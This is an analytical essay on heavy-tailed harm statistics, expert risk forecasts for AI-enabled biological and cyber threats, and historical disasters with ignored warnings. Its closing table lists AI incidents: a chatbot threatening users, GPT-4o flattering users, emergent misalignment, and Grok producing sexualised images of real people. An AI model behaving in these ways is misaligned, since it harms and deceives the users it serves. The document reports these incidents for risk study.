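The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest harm counted, the probability that an event exceeds some size x is

**P(harm > x) = (m/x)^α**

The tail exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. When α = 2, events above ten times a given size are a hundred times as rare as events above that size. When α = 1, they are ten times as rare, and when α = 0.7, only five times as rare.

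As long as α is above 1, events larger than x have an average size of αx/(α − 1). The worst fraction p of events are those larger than m·p^(−1/α). Multiplying p by the average size of these events, and dividing by the average over all events, gives the share of the total harm that they account for:

**share held by the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)**

When α = 2, the worst 1% of events hold 10% of the harm. When α = 1.1, they hold about 66%.

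At α = 1 or below, the formula no longer applies. The probability of larger events falls no faster than their size rises, so the average, which is the sum of size times probability, is infinite. Any actual record still has a finite average, but it tends to climb as the record gets longer. With α = 0.7, doubling the number of events typically multiplies the total harm by about 2.7, and even in a very long record the total is on average only 3.3 times the single largest event. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) warn that the law of large numbers, which normally lets people learn an average by collecting more cases, fails here.

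Real harms have a ceiling, since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. The true average is therefore finite, but it depends on where the ceiling is and on the shape of the tail near it.

### Measured exponents

To estimate α, researchers usually choose a threshold above which the tail looks regular. In the simplest method, they average ln(x/threshold) over the events above it, and α is 1 divided by that average. Many then generate artificial data from the fitted curve and check whether the real events deviate from the curve more than the artificial ones do.

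In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected the death tolls of epidemics that each killed more than a thousand people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death caused nearly two-fifths of all the deaths.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) instead measured intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They excluded epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments changed how later ones ended. The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, but a single curve fitted their intensities. At the 2000–2019 rate of new outbreaks, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about every 400 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, one would occur every 127 years.

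In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) counted the personal identities stolen in each of 956 data thefts, most of them American. Thefts became far more frequent until mid-2006, when their rate levelled off, but the proportion of large to small thefts stayed the same throughout. The number of stolen identities is only a rough measure of harm, because many victims lose no money.

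Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, had a language model search insurance claims for incidents that hit at least two organisations, then ranked these by number of victims. The largest was the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. If that cost $2 billion, the curve they fitted to the incidents implies a $200 billion event every 206 years on average. But when they resampled their data, this estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years. The insurance data also end in 2024, before AI models could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the curve mostly describes attacks by humans.

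Clauset fitted a power law to deaths in interstate wars. Clauset and Woodard (2013), *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, had earlier done the same for terrorism. Both papers, like Henderson's, give the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so the table subtracts one from each.

| Harm | Data | Measure of size | α | How much rarer a tenfold larger event is |
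|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics, 429 BC to 2020 | Deaths | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Epidemics, Marani and colleagues | 395 epidemics, 1600 to 1945 | Deaths per year, relative to world population | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Data thefts, Maillart and Sornette | 956 thefts, 2000 to 2008 | Identities stolen | 0.7 | 5 times |
| Cyber incidents with several victims, Henderson and colleagues | More than 150 incidents, 2020 to 2024 | Organisations hit | 0.74 | 5.5 times |
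| Interstate wars, Clauset | 95 wars, 1823 to 2003 | Battle deaths | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Terrorist attacks, Clauset and Woodard | 13,274 deadly attacks, 1968 to 2007 | Deaths | 1.4 | 25 times |

Only terrorism has an exponent above 1. The fit covers attacks that killed at least ten people, and the worst 1% of those would account for about 27% of the deaths. Exponents below 1 are common for other kinds of harm too. Chen and Wang list estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' losses from fraud, errors and failed systems.

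### How far the fits can be trusted

The physicist Álvaro Corral doubts that the epidemic record shows a power law. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020), he fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, which also has a heavy tail but always has a finite average. It fit about as well as the power law. The power law passed his test only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising as he raised the size threshold, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a log-normal for cyber incidents either.

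Two standard errors either side of Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of α cover values from about 0.4 to 1.7, so even their own data do not rule out a finite average. They checked that the result holds with random errors of 20% in each death toll, but that doesn't address how few large epidemics there are in the data.

Corral's later paper, *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024), matters more for comparing threats by expected harm. In it, Corral kept α at 0.62 and changed only how the tail ends near the size of the world's population. The average death toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people then ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. The data cannot show which version is right, because almost no epidemics fall in the range where the versions differ.

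One of his versions cuts the power law off at 8 billion deaths. In that version, half of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill more than about 1.35 billion people, roughly ten times the toll of the Black Death. So for one of the best-documented hazards in history, half of the expected harm may come from events larger than any on record. Marani and colleagues estimated in a conference abstract that a pandemic killing most people alive would recur in less than 12,000 years, but they did not repeat the figure in their published paper.

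Quiet periods are equally hard to interpret. Only five large interstate wars began between 1940 and 2003, which many scholars take as a sign that the world became more peaceful. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as quiet. The calm would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change. A few years of widespread AI use without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence.

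Still, records of smaller events can help estimate the chance of larger ones. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist attack. Clauset and Woodard removed them from the data and estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that size between 1968 and 2007, so a statistician could have considered such an attack a real possibility beforehand. In a published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, White (2013) objected to predicting rare events from past history alone. This objection is stronger for AI than for terrorism, since the extrapolation assumes that the causes of past events still operate in the same way.

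### What AI incident records can show

Nobody has yet measured a severity exponent for harms from AI. The nearest attempt is *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), which analysed 1,498 incidents from a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), each rated for severity on ten kinds of harm. The paper extended the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to handle direct, indirect and inferred harm together. The ratings were most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harms.

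This measures how unevenly the ratings are spread, and it can't be converted into α because a rating scale has a top category, which might include both an incident that killed ten people and one that killed ten million. Concentration can also be high simply because most incidents involve no harm of the kind being rated, which is probably partly why environmental harm scores so high.

Reported incidents are not a fair sample. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of reports depends on how dangerous a system is, how widely people use it, and how readily journalists report its failures. Without separate figures for use and reporting, no one can tell which of the three has changed. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news stories, shows a heavy tail, but in the number of news reports per incident, which reflects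 public attention more than damage.

Even a complete record of AI incidents so far would contain no engineered pandemic and no AI system that permanently escaped human control, so the case for listing those threats has to rest on something other than past incidents.

### What heavy tails imply for a short list

Heavy tails give one reason to concentrate effort on a few threats. In Corral's version with the sharp cut-off, about 91% of the epidemics above 200,000 deaths kill fewer than 10 million people, and these account for only 6% of the expected deaths. A government that prepared only for the other 9% of epidemics would be preparing for 94% of the expected deaths. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can ignore many moderate harms and still prepare for most of the expected harm, provided that it has correctly identified which threats could produce the extremes.

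Cirillo and Taleb argue that nobody should compare deaths from contagious diseases with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, because infections multiply and accidents do not. This distinction offers a way to identify severe threats. Pathogens spread between people, malicious software spreads between machines, and an AI system that could copy itself might spread in a similar way, which is a good reason for biology, cyberattack and autonomous AI to be on the list. But bank runs, military escalation and the failure of a software component that thousands of companies share can also spread, so a developer that used this criterion would have to consider some threats that its current list omits.

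Heavy tails also make it hard to judge the size of an omitted threat from experience. Suppose a listed threat strikes once every ten years, always kills at least 1,000 people, and has α = 2. Its average toll is 2,000 deaths, or 200 a year. An unlisted threat has the same minimum toll but strikes once a century and has α = 1.05. Its average toll is 21,000 deaths, or 210 a year, which makes it slightly worse than the listed threat. But a typical century would include about ten listed events and one unlisted event, and the median toll of an unlisted event is only about 2,000. The listed threat would then appear to cause about nine-tenths of the harm.

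The comparison is also very sensitive to α. If the unlisted threat has α = 1.1 instead of 1.05, its expected harm falls by almost half. Clauset's estimate of the exponent for wars has a margin of error of 0.07, and Clauset and Woodard's estimate for terrorism has a margin of 0.1, even with data on thousands of attacks. No realistic amount of data would settle which of the two threats in the example is worse. If two threats both have exponents below 1, the ratio between their expected harms depends mostly on how often they occur and on the ceilings the analyst assumes.

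None of this is evidence that an unlisted threat does outweigh the listed ones. Any imagined danger can look enormous if it is given a heavy enough tail, and the listed threats probably have heavy tails too. Advocates of exploration still need to identify a mechanism by which the harm could grow very large. But past losses don't establish that the listed threats account for 90% of the total, so advocates of concentration can't rely on them for that claim.

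### Estimates for biology and cyberattack

Since the record is so uninformative, estimates for the listed threats rely on threat models and on experts' judgements of how likely the harm is and how much AI changes it.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected such judgements for biology from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in a test in April 2025. The median estimate fell back to 0.4% if the models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA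 orders was compulsory.

These figures are useful because they are conditional on a capability that evaluators could test for, and the experts' answers implied that its arrival would increase the risk fivefold. The survey also shows how much two specific safeguards might reduce that risk, but it does not provide an expected death toll. If human-caused epidemics had tolls like those in Corral's versions of the historical tail, a yearly probability of 1.5% would mean about 40,000 to 450,000 expected deaths a year. The experts' answers do not narrow that elevenfold range, and an engineered pathogen need not resemble a natural one.

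In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI's Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models, each of a particular kind of cyberattack. They broke each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. They then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. Some estimates came from human experts and others from language models playing the part of experts, with scores on hacking benchmarks as a guide. They multiplied these factors to get the expected damage.

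Multiplying the four factors also compounds their errors. If each could independently be wrong by a factor of three, the product could typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. But someone who disagrees with the result can say which factor they think is wrong and look for evidence on it, for example by counting attacks or running a trial with novices. The nine models still cover only the attacks that somebody thought to model, so their sum would omit any new pathway to cyber harm.

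### Why "everything else" is mostly judgement

No one can build a threat model for a threat that hasn't been described. Carpenter and colleagues observe that an analyst must already know "something about what could go wrong" to specify how much harm an event would cause. Analysts could build threat models for unlisted risks, and may do so for some, but they can't for risks no one has imagined.

The Good–Turing method, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds observed exactly once by the total number of observations. If a tenth of all recorded incidents were each the only one of their kind, the next incident would have about a one-in-ten chance of being of a new kind.

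The estimate depends on how finely people divide incidents into kinds. The MIT tracker sorts its incidents into seven domains, the smallest of which has 24 incidents. These domains are broad enough to cover almost anything, and none has only one incident, so the method puts the chance of a new kind at zero. A finer division would give a higher figure. The method also estimates only how often new kinds appear, and because harm has a heavy tail, that frequency reveals little about how much harm they do.

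In a tournament that ended in October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100. Subject experts' median estimates were 6% in total, 3% for AI, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. The median estimates of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on short-term questions, were 1% in total, 0.38% for AI, 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.074% for nuclear war. Subtracting these three risks leaves about a quarter of the experts' total and more than half of the superforecasters' total for everything else. But medians from separate questions need not add up, and nobody asked the participants to estimate the remainder directly. They also answered before ChatGPT was released.

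Ord did estimate it directly. In *The Precipice* (2020) he gives his own probabilities of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks caused by humans | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks caused by humans | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, and environmental damage of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 for each of the three |
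| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord gives engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks the same probability, but on very different evidence. For pandemics, he can draw on the history of state weapons programmes, accidents at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and the falling cost of genetic engineering. He would have a reason to lower that estimate if the cost stopped falling or governments secured the laboratories. For unforeseen risks, he has little beyond the thought experiment about the scientists of 1930. It is hard to think of a discovery about a particular technology that should move that estimate from 1 in 30 to 1 in 60.

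Unaligned AI and engineered pandemics make up about 70% of the sum of Ord's risk estimates. Almost all of the rest comes from unforeseen and "other" risks. If the allocation model's other values stay at their base case, a split of 70 to 30 would give exploration about a fifth of the budget, twice as much as in the base case.

Ord says any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimates for the two listed threats were three times too high and his estimates for everything else three times too low, or the reverse, the share of risk outside the listed threats could range from under 5% to nearly 80%. The best share of effort for exploration would then range from under 4% to 37%. His entries for unforeseen and other risks also cover every technology, including many dangers that AI developers could not reduce by studying their own models. The relevant share for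 a developer is therefore probably smaller than Ord's figures suggest, but no one has a good way to estimate how much smaller.

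## Whether the largest past harms were unanticipated

Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks depends largely on the claim that earlier experts missed the worst dangers of the century ahead. Advocates of exploration often go further and claim that great disasters usually come from sources nobody was watching. Enough records of past disasters exist to check this, at least roughly.

A harm that "nobody saw coming" may have been undescribed, ignored or unexpected in form. It was *undescribed* if no one had written about it before it began. It was *ignored* if someone had described it in print but the people who could have prevented it did not know, did not believe it or did not act. It was *unexpected in form* if the kind of harm was familiar but it arrived by a new pathway. More searching is the obvious remedy only for undescribed harms. The remedy for ignored harms is to act on what people already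 know, and deep testing can find new pathways for familiar harms.

### Eight well-known disasters

The warnings in the table are early and clear, though there may be earlier ones. The last column is a matter of judgement.

| Harm | Early published warning | When people recognised the harm | Scale | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898: a British factory inspector reports injured lungs | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955 to 1964 for cancers | 250,000 to 400,000 deaths expected in the EU over 35 years | Ignored |
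| Leaded petrol | 1925: American doctors warn of lead in city air | 1970s | Ending its use prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year, on a UN estimate | Ignored |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974: two chemists predict ozone loss | 1985 over Antarctica, 1988 worldwide | Up to half the ozone over Antarctica in spring | Undescribed |
| Thalidomide | 1961: doctors report babies with malformed limbs | 1961 | More than 10,000 children | Unexpected in form |
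| 2008 financial crisis | 2005: Raghuram Rajan, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, warns of hidden risks in banking | 2007 to 2008 | Up to $10 trillion or more in lost US output | Unexpected in form |
| September 11 attacks | 1999: a Library of Congress report suggests al-Qaeda might crash an aircraft into the Pentagon | 2001 | 2,977 people killed | Unexpected in form |
| Fukushima nuclear accident | 2001: geologists describe deposits from a giant tsunami in the year 869 | 2011 | More than 150,000 people left their homes | Ignored |
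| COVID-19 | 2007: Hong Kong virologists call SARS-like viruses in bats a "time bomb" | 2020 | 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, on a World Health Organization estimate | Ignored |

Of these harms, only the damage to the ozone layer had clearly not been described in advance. COVID-19, leaded petrol and asbestos have the highest death tolls, and all three had warnings in print years or decades earlier. This counts against the view that the largest harms usually come as a complete surprise.

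But eight famous cases cannot show how often each kind of surprise occurs, and adding just one could change the results. AIDS, for example, has killed more than 40 million people, and nobody had described it before doctors noticed the first cases in 1981. Infectious disease was already a known category, so AIDS counts as unexpected in form.

Several of the labels are also debatable. Rajan described how bankers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks, but few people explained in advance how losses on American mortgages would stop banks around the world from lending to each other. Someone who thinks Rajan's warning was specific enough would label the crisis as ignored. The label for COVID-19 could shift toward unanticipated, because many governments had written their pandemic plans for influenza.

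A broad category can be useful even when its details are wrong. In an interview that Dickens quotes, Ord said that people in the early nuclear age were not misguided to fear that the bomb could end humanity, even though nobody had yet thought of nuclear winter. Schubert's suggestion about AI is another example.

### CFCs, which nobody suspected

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped introduce two of the products in the table. In 1921 his team discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and he kept promoting it after lead poisoning had made him ill. In 1929 he recommended chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for refrigerators. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but Midgley had no warning about CFCs.

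Before CFCs were introduced, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs avoided that danger and hardly reacted with anything. By 1974 manufacturers were making more than 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, about forty times as much as in 1945.

In the European Environment Agency's *Halocarbons, the ozone layer and the precautionary principle* (2001), Joseph Farman, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, concludes that a conventional risk assessment of CFCs in 1965 would have found no known grounds for concern. Laboratory papers from 1907 and 1934 had shown that chlorine helps light to break down ozone. But Farman thinks assessors would have dismissed this evidence because the upper atmosphere contains at least 10,000 times as much ozone as CFCs.

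What makes so little chlorine dangerous is that it survives the reaction:

1. CFCs drift upwards for years, because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them.
2. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule.
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

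The chlorine atom can then attack another ozone molecule, and another.

The discovery began with research unrelated to safety. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica with a detector he had invented and found CFCs everywhere. He was measuring them because they were a convenient tracer of air movement. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes the conclusion he published in 1973, that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

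Sherwood Rowland, a chemist in California, read Lovelock's results and wondered where the gases eventually went. Rowland (1987) recalled asking the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactive isotopes, to let him study what happened to the gases in the atmosphere. Mario Molina joined him that autumn. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, reports that the two had their answer within four months, because other scientists had already published all the data they needed.

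This is a very strong example for advocates of exploration. Two people working for four months identified a threat to nearly all life on land by asking a question that manufacturers had not asked in four decades. But the timing mattered. A search in 1930 or 1965 would probably have failed, although Farman thinks it "just possible" that an assessment in 1965 would have speeded up the research. By 1973 Rowland had Lovelock's measurements, and scientists had already spent three years arguing about whether exhaust from supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. So nobody had imagined the risk when Midgley chose CFCs, but by the time Molina and Rowland began work, they were looking for a new cause of a harm that others had described.

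The form of the damage surprised the experts again. They had expected the first losses high above the tropics, but Farman and his colleagues found severe losses over Antarctica, in a long series of measurements begun purely for research. NASA's satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as suspect. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans based on the prediction alone, but governments did not agree on a worldwide treaty until 1987, two years after Farman's team published its results.

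Schummer argues that scientists have a moral duty to look for hazards, and he holds up Molina and Rowland as models. But he says a complete search would require testing every combination of chemicals under every condition, which would leave no time for other research. He therefore thinks researchers must begin where they suspect the greatest harm. This rule sounds much like the case for a short list.

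### Asbestos, which inspectors reported in 1898

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. The following year Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one left alive.

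Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody checked what the man had said about his nine colleagues. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

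Britain's first proper health study of asbestos workers, in 1930, examined 363 people and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The disease affected 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more and none of those who had done so for less than four. These numbers are probably too low, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness. Parliament had rules on dust in force by 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years.

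Asbestos also caused harms that Deane had not described. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa traced 45 of 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, to contact with asbestos. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough, and the disease took about 40 years to appear. Such delays helped the industry, because by the time anyone could count the deaths from old working conditions, employers could say conditions had improved.

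So the harm from asbestos took a partly unexpected form. But a factory that had controlled its dust because of Deane's report would also have prevented many of the cancers, even if nobody had known about the cancer risk. The work that was not done was mostly cheap and unglamorous: following up one patient's story, keeping the death records that Deane had asked for, and enforcing the rules. If the British government had instead doubled its spending on the search for undiscovered hazards, it might have done very little for asbestos workers.

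### What the European case studies found

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, contains 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs. The editors asked that each study cover when the first credible warning appeared, what regulators then did or failed to do, what the consequences were, and what others could learn from it. In many cases decades passed between the warning and effective action, and in some more than a century. The first warning about radiation, for example, came in 1896.

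The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes *institutional ignorance*, where somebody in society has the relevant knowledge but the decision-makers do not, from *societal ignorance*, where nobody has it. It found institutional ignorance in most of its cases and societal ignorance in many, so some cases involved both.

Institutions often overlooked harms because they asked the wrong experts. Specialists in engines and air pollution assessed the chemical MTBE before American refiners began adding it to petrol. Their assessment essentially disregarded available information that MTBE persisted in groundwater and made it taste and smell bad. In other cases, officials had the right advice but neglected it. A British committee foresaw in the 1960s that routine use of antibiotics on farms would breed resistant bacteria, but regulators did not follow up its concerns until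 the 1990s.

The editors recommend research and long-term monitoring to address societal ignorance, though they do not expect these always to help. For example, one model of Canadian fisheries became less predictable as researchers added more biological data. The editors also suggest looking for properties that would make any surprise worse. CFCs were new to nature, lasted for decades and spread around the whole planet. A regulator in 1950 could have known all this without suspecting any harm to ozone, and could have concluded that any problem that appeared would last for many years. This approach limits the damage from a risk that nobody has identified.

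These studies cannot show what share of disasters had warnings, because the editors chose cases in which regulators had acted too late. The European Environment Agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which has chapters on leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco, also consists mostly of such cases. Even so, the agency accepts in its *Conclusions* to the 2001 volume that some of the harms in that volume could not have been foreseen.

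### What engineers left off their lists

Engineering provides a clearer test than history, because engineers list every failure they can think of, estimate the total risk, and later learn how often the machine fails.

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 per flight. After the accident, analysts who worked through the possible failures put it at roughly 1 in 100. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces the error to the 1960s, when NASA's risk estimates for the Moon programme were so alarming that the agency stopped producing them. The Shuttle was then designed without such estimates.

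NASA later repeated the calculation for the Shuttle's early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how analysts applied lessons from 30 years of operation to the vehicle as it was in 1981. As collectSPACE reported, they found the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight. If the risk was about 1 in 100 by the end, it must have been about 1 in 10 at the beginning. John Shannon, who managed the programme, said, "There was no way to know at the time."

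That is only partly true. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's working engineers already put the risk at about 1 in 100. Better communication inside NASA could therefore have corrected the managers' estimate by a factor of 1,000. But the remaining factor of ten, between the engineers' figure and the reconstruction, accounts for more of the danger. Over the first 25 flights, the expected number of Shuttles lost is almost zero under the managers' figure, 0.25 under the engineers' figure, and 2.5 under the reconstruction.

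The reconstruction may be too pessimistic. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing 24 flights without losing a Shuttle, as it did before the Challenger disaster. But if the reconstruction is even roughly right, most of the early risk came from failures that engineers had missed or badly underestimated.

NASA calls this "unknown and underappreciated" risk, but only the unknown part is a reason to search for new threats. Both Shuttle losses came from underappreciated risks, defects that managers knew about and had come to accept. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the booster seals on earlier flights and argued against launching Challenger in the cold. Insulating foam had struck orbiters many times before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

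One remedy is to leave a safety margin, which requires no new discoveries. In 2014 NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the true risk of a new rocket could be well above the calculated risk, especially on early flights, and asked for a healthy margin between the two. If early flights tend to be ten times as dangerous as calculated, a programme that accepts a risk of 1 in 100 should demand a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000.

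In 1975 a US government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that a nuclear reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and cores had melted in three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident in about 4,800 reactor-years, four times Rasmussen's rate. If his estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%.

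This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, who had studied two American reactors. American plants had one of the three accidents in fewer than 4,000 reactor-years. At the rate he estimated, the chance of at least one in that time was nearly 18%, so the American record alone doesn't refute him. His study also gave a range for the frequency of an accident like Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports it as 1 in 250 to 1 in 25,000 reactor-years, which is so wide that experience could hardly contradict it.

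How the accidents happened is more informative than how often they happened. American regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, coolant escaped slowly, and the operators misread what was happening. The accident led to the hazard regulators feared most, but by a route they had not concentrated on. Rasmussen's team had already identified small leaks as an important danger, and in 1977 a valve had stuck open similarly at a reactor in Ohio. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the company had not passed his warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

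### False alarms

Acting on every warning would waste effort on some that were wrong. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this has happened. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real.

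Only four of the 88 cases passed, even though most of the list came from writers trying to show that regulators overreact. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which has damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. The science was unsettled for another third. Most of the others were alarms that regulators never acted on, or cases where the critics had considered only one of several dangers.

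Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of the count used questionable criteria that labelled many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had shown any harm. The count is also too narrow for judging exploration, because it excludes fears that regulators rejected, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Somebody still had to investigate those fears, and a team searching for new threats would spend much of its time on similar leads.

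One of the four genuine false alarms shows how hard they are to recognise. In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and every earlier new strain on record had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

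The vaccination programme may still have been a reasonable bet. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so if the vaccine could have prevented a repeat entirely and caused no harm, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a repeat was above about 3.5%. The bigger mistake was probably skipping a cheaper step that one adviser suggested, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control doubted whether officials could distribute it in time, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

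### Prevented disasters and forgotten warnings

All these records suffer from selection, and the biases run in different directions.

Schummer points out that disasters attract far more attention than the work that prevents them. A harm that people foresee and stop rarely becomes a famous case, so histories of disaster make foresight look rarer than it is. Thalidomide is a partial exception, because it caused a disaster in some countries and not in others. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957, when scientists commonly believed that the placenta protected a foetus, according to another chapter of the European Environment Agency volume. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. Reports of nerve damage in adults increased her doubts, and she asked for proof that the drug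 was safe in pregnancy. She was already keeping it off the American market before anyone published a report of the birth defects. A general rule that a company must show its drug is safe, and an official who insisted on it, protected American families.

Hindsight has the opposite effect and makes foresight look more common. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that once people know how an event turned out, they overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Investigators also know what to look for. After September 11 they could find both the 1999 report and a 1994 Tom Clancy thriller in which a pilot crashes an airliner into the US Capitol. Suppose experts publish 1,000 warnings a year and five come true. An inquiry into each of those five disasters will find a warning that officials ignored, but the officials also had 995 other warnings and no obvious way to tell which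 ones would come true. Some of the harms listed as ignored in the table may have been ignored for this reason.

No record includes harms that nobody has noticed yet. Leaded petrol was on sale for half a century before most governments accepted how much damage it did, and a historian writing in 1950 might have listed it among the false alarms. Undescribed harms, particularly slow ones, are probably more common than the table suggests.

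A fairer test would start with all the warnings people gave at the time, whether or not they proved true. Allan Mazur did this for 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects including the pesticide DDT, fluoride in water, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he looked for features visible at the start of each controversy that separated the true warnings from the false ones. He considered who raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had, and how the media covered it. If such features are reliable, an organisation could use them to choose which warnings to follow up. This would help most with harms that some people have described but others have ignored.

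## What has surprised AI developers so far

AI has repeatedly surprised the companies that build it, though it has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of asbestos or COVID-19. Journalists, researchers and the companies have documented many of these surprises well enough to compare whether anybody had described the risk, whether a safety framework listed it, who noticed it, and how much harm followed.

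| Case | Described beforehand? | On lists of severe threats? | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot threatens users, February 2023 | Partly | No frameworks existed yet | Users and journalists | Slight |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots, 2023 onwards | Yes | No | Users, families, doctors and journalists | Deaths, with the chatbots' role in dispute |
| Emergent misalignment, February 2025 | No | Only under broad headings such as loss of control | Researchers, by accident | None outside experiments |
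| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | Yes | No | Some testers, then users | Unclear |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people, December 2025 to January 2026 | Yes | No | Users and journalists | Millions of images |
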